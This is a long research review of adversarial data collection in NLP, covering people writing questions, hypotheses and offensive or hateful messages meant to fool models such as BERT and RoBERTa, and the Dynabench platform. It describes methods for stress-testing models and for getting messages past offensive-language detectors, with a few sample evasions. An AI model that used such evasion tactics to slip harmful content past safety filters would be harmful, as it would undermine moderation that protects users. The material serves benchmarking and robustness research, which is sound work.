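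One likely cause is faulty questions, since selecting the questions a model fails also selects the writers' mistakes. One of the questions that fooled BERT is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks for two things when the answer must be a single span. Another asks where the workers of an Indian stock exchange will come from, although the passage mentions only that some staff will come from the Bombay exchange. If every faulty question fools the model, and two thirds of the random set fooled it, faulty questions are about one and a half times as common in the fooled set as in the random set. Kaushik and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they could have had people check every training question.

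Nie and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for Adversarial NLI, but they compared verified successes with unverified failures, and their tests were adversarial. They also did not try a mixture of successes and failures, like the random set.

### The writers asked about different things

The fooled set may also leave out ordinary questions that a model needs to practise. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the 1,130 questions in each BERT development set:

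| First word | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Only 4% of the questions that fooled BERT begin with "when", compared with 13% of the standard questions. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers who noticed this had a reason to ask about something else. Writers trying to fool ELECTRA also asked about dates less often. Each set had 1,456 questions, and 86 were about dates in the set that fooled ELECTRA, compared with 157 in the random set and 223 in the standard set.

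A model trained on the fooled set therefore gets little practice with questions about dates and people, which are common in ordinary datasets. The order of the three sets fits this explanation, since the random set lies between the other two in both its mix of questions and its average scores. But other differences between the sets would produce the same order. A direct test would be to train on adversarial questions selected to match the standard set's mix of first words and see whether the losses shrink.

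The researchers also sorted samples of 100 questions from each set by type. Eleven questions in the sample that fooled BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 in the random sample and 7 in the standard one. This could help explain the better scores on DROP. However, the three ELECTRA samples had 8, 9 and 10 such questions, with the most in the standard sample, and RoBERTa still gained almost seven points on DROP from the random ELECTRA set. Practice with numbers can't be the whole reason, unless samples of 100 were too small to show a difference.

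Some workers wrote trick questions that had little to do with reading. One asked for "the number in the passage that is one digit less than the largest number", although workers had been told not to ask about the structure of the passage. The checks removed most such questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit until the model fails, which would keep the topics closer to those of ordinary questions.

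### Why *Beat the AI* looked more favorable

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions reduced performance on ordinary ones little or not at all when BiDAF was the model in the loop, but more when the model was stronger. Kaushik and colleagues used only strong models in their randomised study, so their results are comparable to those for the stronger models in *Beat the AI*. The two studies even found roughly similar losses for RoBERTa. Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, instead of ordinary ones, lowered its F1 on SQuAD by 7.7 points in *Beat the AI* and by 4.6 in the randomised study.

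The result also depends on which outside datasets are used for testing. *Beat the AI* used two, DROP and Natural Questions. If Kaushik and colleagues had tested RoBERTa only on these, they would have found only gains from training on the random adversarial questions, with exact match rising by 13.7 points on one and 0.2 on the other. Exact match fell on other datasets, such as SearchQA (from 24.9% to 17.0%) and TextbookQA (from 35.6% to 29.8%).

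When Bartolo and colleagues mixed adversarial questions with all of SQuAD, the drop in SQuAD scores disappeared. They tested these mixed models only on SQuAD and on their own adversarial questions, and the randomised study suggests that this is not enough. In that study, adding the original data also restored scores on questions from the original source, but RoBERTa still lost points on questions from other sources if the added questions had all fooled BERT.

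The controls also differed. *Beat the AI* used SQuAD as its control, and the SQuAD writers had followed different instructions, so some of the benefit it attributes to the model in the loop may come from the wording of the task. In the randomised study, the control group used the same interface without the model, so better instructions would have helped all three groups.

### How far the result reaches

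The experiment provides good evidence that, with one round of data collection, short passages and 11,000 to 15,000 new questions, adversarial questions were not better general-purpose training data than ordinary ones for the models of 2019 and 2020. Several features of the design limit what else we can conclude.

The models in the loop were easy to fool. Writers who never saw the model produced questions almost as hard for it as those from writers paid to fool it. The original BERT answered 29.6% of the random adversarial test questions exactly, compared with 32.5% of the standard ones about the same passages. For ELECTRA, the figures were 40.2% and 44.8%. The test used passages on which the model had already failed at least once, which lowers both scores. Trying to fool a model that rarely fails, such as the RoBERTa model used in Adversarial NLI, might change the questions more.

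The researchers also never retrained the model in the loop. If they had, a second group of writers would have faced a model that had learned from the first group's questions, and would have had to find new ways to fool it. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) examines what happens over many such rounds.

The comparison matched the number of questions and not their cost, which in one respect favored adversarial collection. A standard question cost $0.15 in wages. On the passages used for the BERT sets, a writer earned about $0.75 + 3.3 \times 0.15 \approx 1.25$ dollars for 3.3 questions that fooled the model, or $0.38 each. The same money would have bought more than twice as many standard questions.

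### Does it matter how people fool the model?

In hate speech detection, a model decides whether a text attacks people for belonging to a protected group. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected 10,996 German examples in four rounds, each with a different way of finding the model's mistakes:

1. Annotators wrote texts freely and saw whether they had fooled the model.
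2. They checked machine translations of English examples that the model got wrong, and could write new ones inspired by these.
3. They checked newspaper sentences that the model had labelled as hate speech. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so nearly all of these were false alarms.
4. They edited difficult examples from earlier rounds so that the correct label changed.

Adding all four rounds to the training data raised the model's score by 18 to 20 points, both on new examples from the project and on HateCheck, an independent set of short tests also designed to find particular weaknesses. On ordinary texts from the web, the score dropped slightly. This resembles the pattern in question answering. No comparison group collected the same amount of ordinary data, so part of the gain may come simply from having more examples.

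The researchers did run a controlled comparison between rounds, adding 800 examples from one round at a time. Rounds with human-written examples helped more, and a mixture of all four rounds gave the most consistent improvement. The results on HateCheck show why mixing helps. Of the newspaper sentences, 98.5% were not hate speech, and after training on 800 of them, the model's score on direct threats fell from 0.94 to 0.67. With 800 examples drawn from all four rounds, the score fell only to 0.87, and with the complete data it did not fall at all.

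So examples chosen for one kind of mistake can teach the model to make the opposite mistake. The questions that fooled BERT may have had a milder version of this problem, with too few dates and names rather than too few threats. *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023) also supports mixing, though its "human-adversarial" examples are similar texts with different labels, whether or not they fool a model. These examples improved robustness most in moderate amounts alongside more varied ones.

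### Hard examples and large language models

No one seems to have repeated the randomised study with large language models. The closest experiments select problems from existing datasets by difficulty, so they can show whether a model learns more from problems it gets wrong, but not the effect of training on questions people write to fool it.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found a clear advantage for hard problems. They had each model attempt every training problem five or ten times, then trained it on the 10% that it failed most often, or on a random 10%. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on grade-school math (GSM8K) and on a task that requires keeping track of objects as people swap them:

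| Model | Math, hardest 10% | Math, random 10% | Objects, hardest 10% | Objects, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 29.5 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.4 | 34.9 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Phi-4 | 37.3 | 36.2 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

This seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues, whose models learned more from a random selection. The training method may explain the difference. Pikus and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and a program gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model then becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage:

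$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6. If all four are right, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing. This soon happens with easy problems. For Qwen3-4B, only 4% of training steps on the easiest math problems produced a mix of right and wrong answers, compared with 19% for random problems and 34% for the hardest. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the given answer, so it can still learn from questions it would get right. It can also learn a wrong answer from a faulty question.

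The evidence for training on hard problems is uneven. On the object task, each subset had only about a dozen problems. The advantage on math was one point for a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on a much harder math competition, but that test has 15 questions, so the scores of 40.0% and 33.3% differ by one question.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the opposite, that reinforcement learning on hard math problems alone did significantly worse than on easy ones or on all of them. A likely reason is that "hard" meant hard for people in that paper and hard for the model in Pikus and colleagues' experiments. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models. They found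 mostly weak correlations between these estimates and human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length.

They then sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. The seven models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, improved most on levels next to the one they trained on. The benefit shrank as the levels grew further apart, and sometimes a model ended up worse than before fine-tuning. Neither the easiest nor the hardest questions helped across the whole range. This agrees with the randomised study, where training on questions that were hard for BERT helped RoBERTa with other hard questions but not with most ordinary ones.

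Choosing examples of the wrong difficulty may matter less for a model that has already learned the subject. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Llama 2 70B saw a few solved examples in its prompt before answering hard questions. Easy examples gave it 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard ones. Such a model mostly needs to learn what kind of answer to give, which easy examples also show.

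Fine-tuning a current model on a small number of questions it gets wrong may also be safe. *ProbeLLM* (2026) finds such questions with an automated search and then fine-tunes the model on them. Performance on error-prone questions improved up to about 150 to 200 training examples and then dipped slightly, which the paper attributes to too many similar failures. Scores on general questions stayed stable throughout. This is a better outcome than RoBERTa's after 11,000 fooling questions, but training on so few examples was also less likely to harm performance on ordinary questions.

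## Do more rounds or machine-written examples change the answer?

The randomised study had only one round of data collection. Adversarial examples might cover more of the task if they were collected over many rounds, with the model retrained after each one. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this idea over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Other researchers tried to make adversarial data cheaper by having a language model write the examples or help people write them.

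### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Twenty rounds on the scale of Adversarial NLI would take years, so Wallace and colleagues reduced the task to ten paragraphs. These came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and covered subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of the physicist Michael Faraday. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses that a paragraph either entailed or did not entail, with no separate "neutral" label. Three groups each wrote 550 hypotheses a round under different conditions:

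- **No model:** standard data collection.
- **Fixed model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed.
- **Retrained model:** workers tried to fool a model that started out the same, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything this group had written.

At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers dropped any hypothesis without clear agreement. This left 7,684 examples from the group without a model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the retrained-model group. In round 20, a worker without a model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". A worker facing the retrained model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", and the model mislabelled it.

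Three of the researchers wrote 680 examples for the main test set and five other NLI specialists wrote 320, all without a model in the loop. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each example, and the researchers removed 21 examples on which nine or fewer chose the intended label. Human accuracy, measured from five further labels per example, was 93.2%.

Over the first four rounds, standard data produced the most accurate model. That model's accuracy then levelled off, while models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. This implies that the standard model's accuracy was about $1 - 0.156/0.74 \approx 79\%$.

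Wallace and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The retrained-model data beat standard data with $p < 0.01$ and fixed-model data with $p < 0.05$. Fixed-model data also beat standard data with $p < 0.05$. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test examples. But each group went through the 20 rounds only once, so the tests don't show whether other workers would have produced the same ranking.

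Part of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa. The researchers also trained ALBERT, a newer model that was not used to collect the data. It scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with fixed-model data and 85.8% with retrained-model data. The 2.7-point gap between standard and retrained-model data is about half of RoBERTa's.

### What retraining changed in the examples

The researchers compared equal-sized samples of the three datasets. Similarity measures how closely a hypothesis matches the most similar other hypothesis in its set, so lower similarity means the hypotheses are more varied.

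| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of all examples that are not entailed | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Share entailed when over 90% of the words overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

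Sentence structure became steadily more complex over the rounds in the retrained-model group but stayed about the same in the other two groups. This supports the idea that retraining forces writers to change tactics. The larger vocabulary is weaker evidence of variety, since hypotheses that are 20% longer would contain more distinct words anyway.

The paper also reports fewer annotation artifacts, but one of its two measures gives stronger evidence than the other. Hypothesis-only accuracy was 5.7 points lower on the retrained-model data than on the standard data, but most of that drop could come from more evenly balanced labels. Always guessing "not entailed" would be right 58.5% of the time in the standard data and 54.6% in the retrained-model data, so the hypothesis-only model beat this guess by about 17 and 15 points, respectively. Some of its accuracy may also come from learned facts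 rather than artifacts, because a model that trains on hundreds of hypotheses about Faraday can learn about his family without seeing the paragraph.

The change in how well word overlap predicts entailment is more convincing. In the standard data, 54.2% of hypotheses with high overlap were entailed, compared with 41.5% of all hypotheses. In the retrained-model data, the figures were 47.3% and 45.4%, so high overlap barely predicted the label.

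### Better coverage of the same paragraphs

The training and test examples were about the same ten paragraphs, with roughly 700 training examples per paragraph. The study therefore shows that adversarial writers eventually covered more of the possible questions about a few texts. It is much weaker evidence about texts outside the training data.

Wallace and colleagues ran two out-of-domain tests, HANS and the mismatched part of MultiNLI. On each test, the models trained on the three datasets had similar accuracy to one another and to the original RoBERTa before training on any of the new data. Removing most of the overlap cue from the new examples did not help even on HANS, which targets that cue. One possible reason is that RoBERTa had already been trained on more than 940,000 older pairs, in which the cue was still common.

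The expert test may also favor adversarial training somewhat. The researchers wanted it to be challenging, and they drew loosely on a list of inference types that Williams and colleagues compiled from Adversarial NLI. Experts looking for varied and difficult inferences may write examples closer to adversarial ones than to ordinary crowdworkers' sentences.

The 20-round study changes one part of the earlier result. With enough rounds, adversarial data can beat standard data on a test that people wrote without a model, if the test covers familiar material. The researchers suggest that using many more paragraphs in the same process could make models more generally robust, but they did not test this.

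### Three rounds of offensive messages

Repeated rounds suit the detection of offensive messages because some people deliberately try to get around the detector. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that the model would accept but that they considered offensive, meaning not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".

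Each of three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original model and the latest retrained one. A separate group wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a model. The researchers added nine inoffensive messages from friendly conversations for every offensive one, and trained models on one, two or three rounds of each kind. The scores are F1 for detecting offensive messages:

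| Offensive messages in the new data | Standard test, standard training | Standard test, adversarial training | Adversarial test, standard training | Adversarial test, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 27.4 | 40.6 |
| 2,000 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 41.7 | 55.5 |
| 3,000 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Adversarial training did far better than standard training on adversarial messages, and more rounds increased its lead. On standard messages, the two were level for two rounds, and then adversarial training fell behind by four points. This is the reverse of the 20-round study, where adversarial data started behind and finished ahead. The tests probably explain much of the difference, because the standard test here came from the same kind of writing as the standard training data, whereas the NLI experts wrote their test separately.

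The retrained models became harder to fool. In round 2, the first retrained model caught 59% of the messages that the original model accepted, and in round 3 its successor caught 78%. In each comparison, both models were tested on the same messages, so differences between writers can't explain these figures.

But the model gained some of this resistance by flagging more harmless messages. On Wikipedia comments, it caught 81.5% of the offensive ones before the three rounds and 86.1% after them, while the share of flagged comments that were actually offensive fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Workers had searched only for offensive messages that the model missed, not for harmless ones that it flagged.

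In a fourth round, workers wrote replies in a conversation, and their average score against the best model from the first three rounds rose from 1.6 successes out of five to 2.89. The model had trained only on single messages, but a reply that is harmless by itself can be insulting in context. For example, one worker answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count".

### Four rounds of hate speech

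In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected 41,255 English texts over four rounds with 20 trained annotators. About 54% of the texts were hateful. The first model, a RoBERTa trained on 11 existing datasets, got 54.7% of the new texts wrong. The error rates in the next three rounds were 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%.

The drop overstates the effect of retraining to an unknown degree, because the task changed too. From round 2 on, annotators wrote half the texts without feedback from the model, by making small edits that reversed the correct label. Some annotators in round 2 also reused sentence templates and changed only the group they named, which made many texts easy for a model to learn. The researchers later banned reusing templates this way.

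A better measure is how earlier rounds affected scores on the round 4 test. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful and non-hateful texts:

| Training data | Round 4 test |
|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 60.9 |
| With round 1 | 63.4 |
| With rounds 1–2 | 71.6 |
| With rounds 1–3 | 73.9 |

The largest gain came in round 2, when the edited texts first appeared. Those edits may have helped more than the attempts to fool the model, but the study did not test the two kinds of text separately. A model trained only on the roughly 8,000 training texts from round 2 scored 74.9, well above the model trained on almost 469,000 older texts. The older datasets defined hate and toxicity in different ways, so part of this improvement probably came from learning the project's own definition.

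Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this test was not fully separate from their data, because the hints they gave annotators in round 2 targeted many of the same weaknesses. They had no control group and did not test the models on an ordinary sample of online posts. Their results support using repeated rounds against people trying to evade a filter, but provide little evidence of how the filter would treat everyday posts.

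### How a model can write adversarial questions

The two projects on offensive language and hate speech relied on people for every example. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used a language model to turn a limited number of human-written adversarial questions into a much larger set. Their program works in four steps.

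1. It selects a Wikipedia passage, usually one that SQuAD also uses.

2. It looks for parts of the passage that people might ask about. A model represents word $i$ as a possible start of an answer by a vector $s_i$, and word $j$ as a possible end by a vector $e_j$. With vectors of length $d$, the probability that the words from $i$ to $j$ form a suitable answer is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d} s_{ik}\, e_{jk}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

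   Scoring every pair separately allows answers to overlap, as "Santa Clara" and "Santa Clara, California" do.

3. It gives the passage and the answer to BART, a model that generates text, which writes a question. The researchers had trained BART on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the 30,000 training questions from *Beat the AI*.

4. It checks the answer with six question-answering models. If at least five agree with the intended answer, it keeps the question. If they don't, but at least two agree on some answer, it uses theirs instead. It discards the rest.

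Given a passage about actors in *Doctor Who* and the answer "Derek Jacobi", a BART model trained only on SQuAD questions generated the question "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" One trained only on adversarial questions generated "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?" The second question requires comparing two parts of the passage.

Many of the questions that pass the checking step are not hard for existing models, since five out of six models can answer them. The program therefore imitates the style of adversarial questions, but its questions don't have to fool a model. This fits the randomised study's finding that people's attempts to fool a model were more useful for training than their successes.

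Correct answers in the training data mattered a great deal. A RoBERTa model trained only on unfiltered machine-written questions scored 32.8 F1 on the RoBERTa questions from *Beat the AI*. The score rose to 45.9 after the researchers corrected answers and removed doubtful ones. This makes it more plausible that faulty questions caused some of the losses in the randomised study. However, the corrected answers also passed on what the six models had learned, which could also explain part of the improvement.

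### Did people find the new model harder to fool?

Bartolo and Thrush's group trained RoBERTa first on 314,811 machine-written questions and then on the human-written ones. They compared it with versions trained only on human-written questions, and with one trained on another 1.5 million machine-written questions about other Wikipedia passages. They then randomly assigned each crowdworker one of the four models to try to fool, and an expert checked each apparent success.

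The last column gives the validated model error rate, calculated for each worker and then averaged so that the most productive workers don't dominate. The other columns give F1 scores on the *Beat the AI* questions.

| Training data | BiDAF questions | BERT questions | RoBERTa questions | Fooled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| With human-written adversarial questions | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
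| With machine-written questions too | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| With 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Training on the machine-written questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model, although it raised scores on the fixed tests by only two to five points. Training on the human-written adversarial questions doubled the score on the RoBERTa questions but lowered the rate at which people fooled the model by only about three percentage points. A large gain on a fixed adversarial test is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle new attempts to fool it.

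Only 30 to 40 workers tested each model, so small differences between error rates are uncertain, including the apparent harm from the extra 1.5 million questions. The halving of the error rate is more certain, because counting all questions together instead of averaging over workers gives a similar drop, from 15.5% to 6.7%.

Training with machine-written questions also made distractor sentences somewhat less effective. According to the appendix of *Models in the Loop*, RoBERTa scored 82.4 on AddSent after training on SQuAD alone, 83.4 after adding human-written adversarial questions, and 86.0 after adding machine-written ones as well. Its scores on ordinary SQuAD were 93.5, 92.5 and 94.8, so the last model still scored nearly nine points lower on AddSent. ELECTRA scored 85.0 on AddSent after training on SQuAD alone. Adding human-written questions raised that score, but adding machine-written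 ones did not raise it further.

### Gains beyond adversarial tests

The machine-written questions also improved RoBERTa's results on nine of the twelve datasets used in the randomised study, most of which were not built adversarially. The largest gain was 8.8 F1, on SearchQA. On six of the datasets, including SQuAD, average F1 was 60.9 after training on SQuAD alone, 64.2 after adding human-written adversarial questions, and 66.3 after also adding the 314,811 machine-written ones.

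These gains do not show that the questions had to be adversarial, because the model also trained on several times as many questions. A control would add the same number of machine-written ordinary questions and test on the same datasets. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* includes a comparison of this kind, but only for SQuAD and the *Beat the AI* tests. The researchers trained one question writer on 10,000 SQuAD questions and another on 10,000 questions that had fooled BiDAF, then had each write about 87,600 questions from the same answers:

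| Questions in the style of | SQuAD | BiDAF questions | BERT questions | RoBERTa questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Questions that fooled BiDAF | 80.4 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 32.5 |

With equal numbers of questions, adversarial-style questions improved results on all three adversarial tests but lowered the SQuAD score by two points. Machine-written questions therefore had the same trade-off as human-written ones. The improvement on the twelve datasets may have come from combining both styles in one generator and producing a very large number of questions.

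### Writing with an assistant

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions with suggestions from an automated assistant. A worker highlights an answer, and the assistant proposes a question, which the worker can use, edit, replace with another suggestion or ignore. In some settings the assistant also proposes the answer. The assistant can first offer the most probable question, the one that the model in the loop answers worst, or the one on which that model is least certain.

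The model in the loop was an ELECTRA trained on SQuAD, *Beat the AI* and machine-written questions. The researchers assigned workers at random to 20 settings, collected 2,000 questions in each, and trained a new ELECTRA on each set. The next table shows five of the settings, with F1 scores in the last two columns.

| Setting | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per fooling question | RoBERTa questions | Twelve datasets |
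|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no assistant | 57 s | 0.63% | 192 min | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Standard, hardest suggestions first | 56 s | 4.02% | 29 min | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 62 s | 1.86% | 81 min | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, suggested answers, most probable questions first | 39 s | 5.63% | 16 min | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, suggested answers, hardest questions first | 44 s | 9.46% | 11 min | 30.3 | 55.2 |

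The assistant made adversarial writing up to 37% faster, multiplied the fooling rate by five, and improved training for the hardest questions. On the twelve datasets, however, no assisted setting did better than adversarial writing without help. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, two assisted settings scored higher than unassisted writing, but by less than a point.

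The comparison without an assistant is more surprising, because it contradicts the randomised study. Adversarial questions scored 6.8 points higher than standard ones on average, and higher on all twelve datasets. DROP and SearchQA account for much of the gain, but the average for the other ten was still 4.7 points higher. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since all 16 adversarial settings averaged at least 54.5 and none of the four standard settings exceeded 54.3.

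Several differences between the studies could be responsible. Workers here almost never fooled the model, so their training data was nearly all failed attempts. Other people also checked every question, rather than about a fifth as in the randomised study, and this would have removed more faulty questions. The training set was also small, at 2,000 questions. Small size alone can't be a general explanation, because standard data was better in the early rounds of the NLI study, when the training sets were also small.

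The results support the view that trying to fool a model is more useful than succeeding. With hard suggestions, workers in a standard setting fooled the model more than twice as often as unassisted adversarial writers, but their questions were less useful on the twelve datasets. Among the adversarial settings, the three with the lowest fooling rates had the three highest averages across those datasets. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggestion do less of the searching that makes adversarial questions varied, but the study did not test this.

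### What an example costs

Each successful question costs more as a model becomes harder to fool. In the live test of machine-written training data, workers earned \$0.20 per question and another \$0.50 for each one confirmed to fool the model. At the overall error rate of 15.5%, a question that fooled the model cost about $0.20/0.155 + 0.50 \approx 1.79$ dollars. For the improved model, whose error rate was 6.7%, it cost about \$3.49. Neither figure includes the expert's time.

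Skilled writers can be faster, but each question that fools a model still takes them many minutes. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their own attempt to fool the best question-answering model of the time with 100 questions. Working alone, they needed about 26 minutes per success. In pairs they needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and in groups of three about 74 minutes. The samples are small, with only five successes for the groups of three, and the successes were counted before other people did the final check.

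They also found that many successful questions were unnatural. For example, the model tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, and it answered "South Pacific Ocean" instead of "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". Such a question may test how answers are scored more than how well the model reads.

The scoring rule also counted some wrong answers as correct. When asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the passage described a sequel to it. The two answers share enough words for an F1 of 0.8, so the system marked the model correct. Romero Diaz and colleagues found ten such cases among their 100 questions. Other studies with the same 40% threshold will have missed some real failures this way.

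Cost per fooling question is the right measure for building a difficult test, but it can be misleading for training data if most of the benefit comes from trying to fool the model. In the assistant study, an adversarial question took only about 8% longer to write than a standard one. In the 20-round NLI study, an adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, including the checks. The researchers still considered it better value because additional standard examples had stopped helping much.

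### Newer language models

All of these experiments used models from 2021 or earlier. The fine-tuning in *ProbeLLM* is more recent, but it did not improve performance on general questions. It also used too few examples to show how hundreds of thousands of checked questions would affect a current model.

Examples written by a newer model would still need to be checked. The 2025 work on machine-written NLI data found that language models can leave stronger hypothesis-only cues than SNLI's crowdworkers did. A large set of such examples could therefore teach a model new shortcuts, even if every label were correct.

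## Can a test that is constantly renewed replace a fixed one?

Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* became fixed tests once published, and models can catch up with a fixed test. By 2021, an ELECTRA model scored within a point of people on the questions written to fool BiDAF. Facebook launched Dynabench on September 24, 2020 to keep such tests difficult. It is a website where people write examples meant to fool current models, and a new round can start whenever the models improve. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), how easily people fool a model is a better indicator of its quality than its score on a static benchmark.

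### Why renew a test at all?

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Models took decades to match people on older benchmarks but only a few years on newer ones. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, they did so in less than a year, although its creators had said that the methods of the time could not solve it. Once most models score near the top, a test no longer shows which one is better or what to fix.

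They also complain that artifacts made many high scores misleading from the start. Special test sets such as HANS can expose this, but they are often small and give unstable scores.

Kiela and colleagues also argue that a model's worst case matters more than its average when people rely on it in critical systems. This supports using adversarial tests, but not necessarily renewing them. Renewal helps because each new model has different weaknesses, which examples that fooled an older model may miss.

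### From a writer to a dataset

Dynabench runs in a web browser, and an example passes through these steps:

1. The writer chooses a task and usually gets a text to work from, such as a passage for question answering.
2. The writer enters an example with its correct answer. The model responds immediately, and the page shows its probabilities. An "inspect model" function shows how much each word contributed, using integrated gradients, the technique that Mudrakarta and colleagues applied to SQuAD.
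3. The writer can explain why the answer is correct and why the example fooled the model, or why it might have.
4. Other people check the examples that fooled the model. For some tasks, they also check those that didn't.
5. The organizers publish the round's examples without the writers' names. Researchers test and train models on them, and stronger models then take over as the models in the loop.

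Organizers can recruit crowdworkers or invite volunteers. Kiela and colleagues especially wanted linguists to take part, because they expected experts to fool models much more often than crowdworkers did.

### Four tasks and their error rates

Dynabench started with four tasks, all in English. For NLI, the organizers used Adversarial NLI as the first three rounds and began a fourth, in which writers faced two models of different designs. For question answering, *Beat the AI* was the first round, and the model in the loop for the second was a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and the first round's data. The hate speech task was the four-round project by Vidgen and colleagues.

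The sentiment task was to label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Its organizers had some workers invent a sentence from scratch and others edit a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences were more varied than the invented ones and usually differed a good deal from the originals.

Kiela and colleagues report these figures:

| Task | Validated model error rate | Examples | Rounds |
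|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |

They conclude that natural language processing is "far from solved" but warn against comparing the tasks, because the interfaces and models differed.

The 33.24% rate of validated errors for NLI is hard to reconcile with the earlier data. The first three rounds, which make up Adversarial NLI, contain 169,265 examples, and about 9.5% of them were validated errors. The fourth round had added only about 1,000 examples. Even if all of those had fooled the models, the rate over all four rounds would be only about 10%. The 33.24% must come from a different way of combining the rounds or counting the examples.

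The counts also show that renewal had barely begun in 2021. *Beat the AI* had already supplied 36,000 of the 36,406 questions, and the hate speech total is the size of the finished dataset. The table mostly described earlier projects that had moved to a shared platform.

### Objections and replies

Kiela and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal and accept that people paid to fool a model will write unnatural text. They suggest starting from real sentences, as in the sentiment task, and also testing models on ordinary data. The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues later gave more reason for this concern, because training on questions written to fool a model usually lowered scores on other datasets.

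Another risk is cyclical progress. If writers concentrate on the latest model's weakness, the next model may overcome it but lose an ability gained in an earlier round. The proposed remedy, borrowed from software testing, is to keep old tests when adding new ones. Models would be tested on all previous rounds and any good fixed test, perhaps with less weight on older rounds. Because every finished round is itself a fixed test, Dynabench would not replace fixed tests under this proposal.

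Kiela and colleagues recommend putting several model designs in the loop so that the examples depend less on any one model. They concede that this can't guarantee fairness to models that don't exist yet, but hope that current models together are a good enough approximation. Phang and colleagues' results on tests selected against a model suggest that this hope needs checking.

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" describes comparison over time as probably the main obstacle to adoption, because a score from this year means little beside one from last year if the test has changed. The paper responds that researchers already accept this in the regular machine translation competitions, where nobody compares a score from 2014 with one from 2016. But an older model that was never run on the new test has no new score, so it drops out of the comparison.

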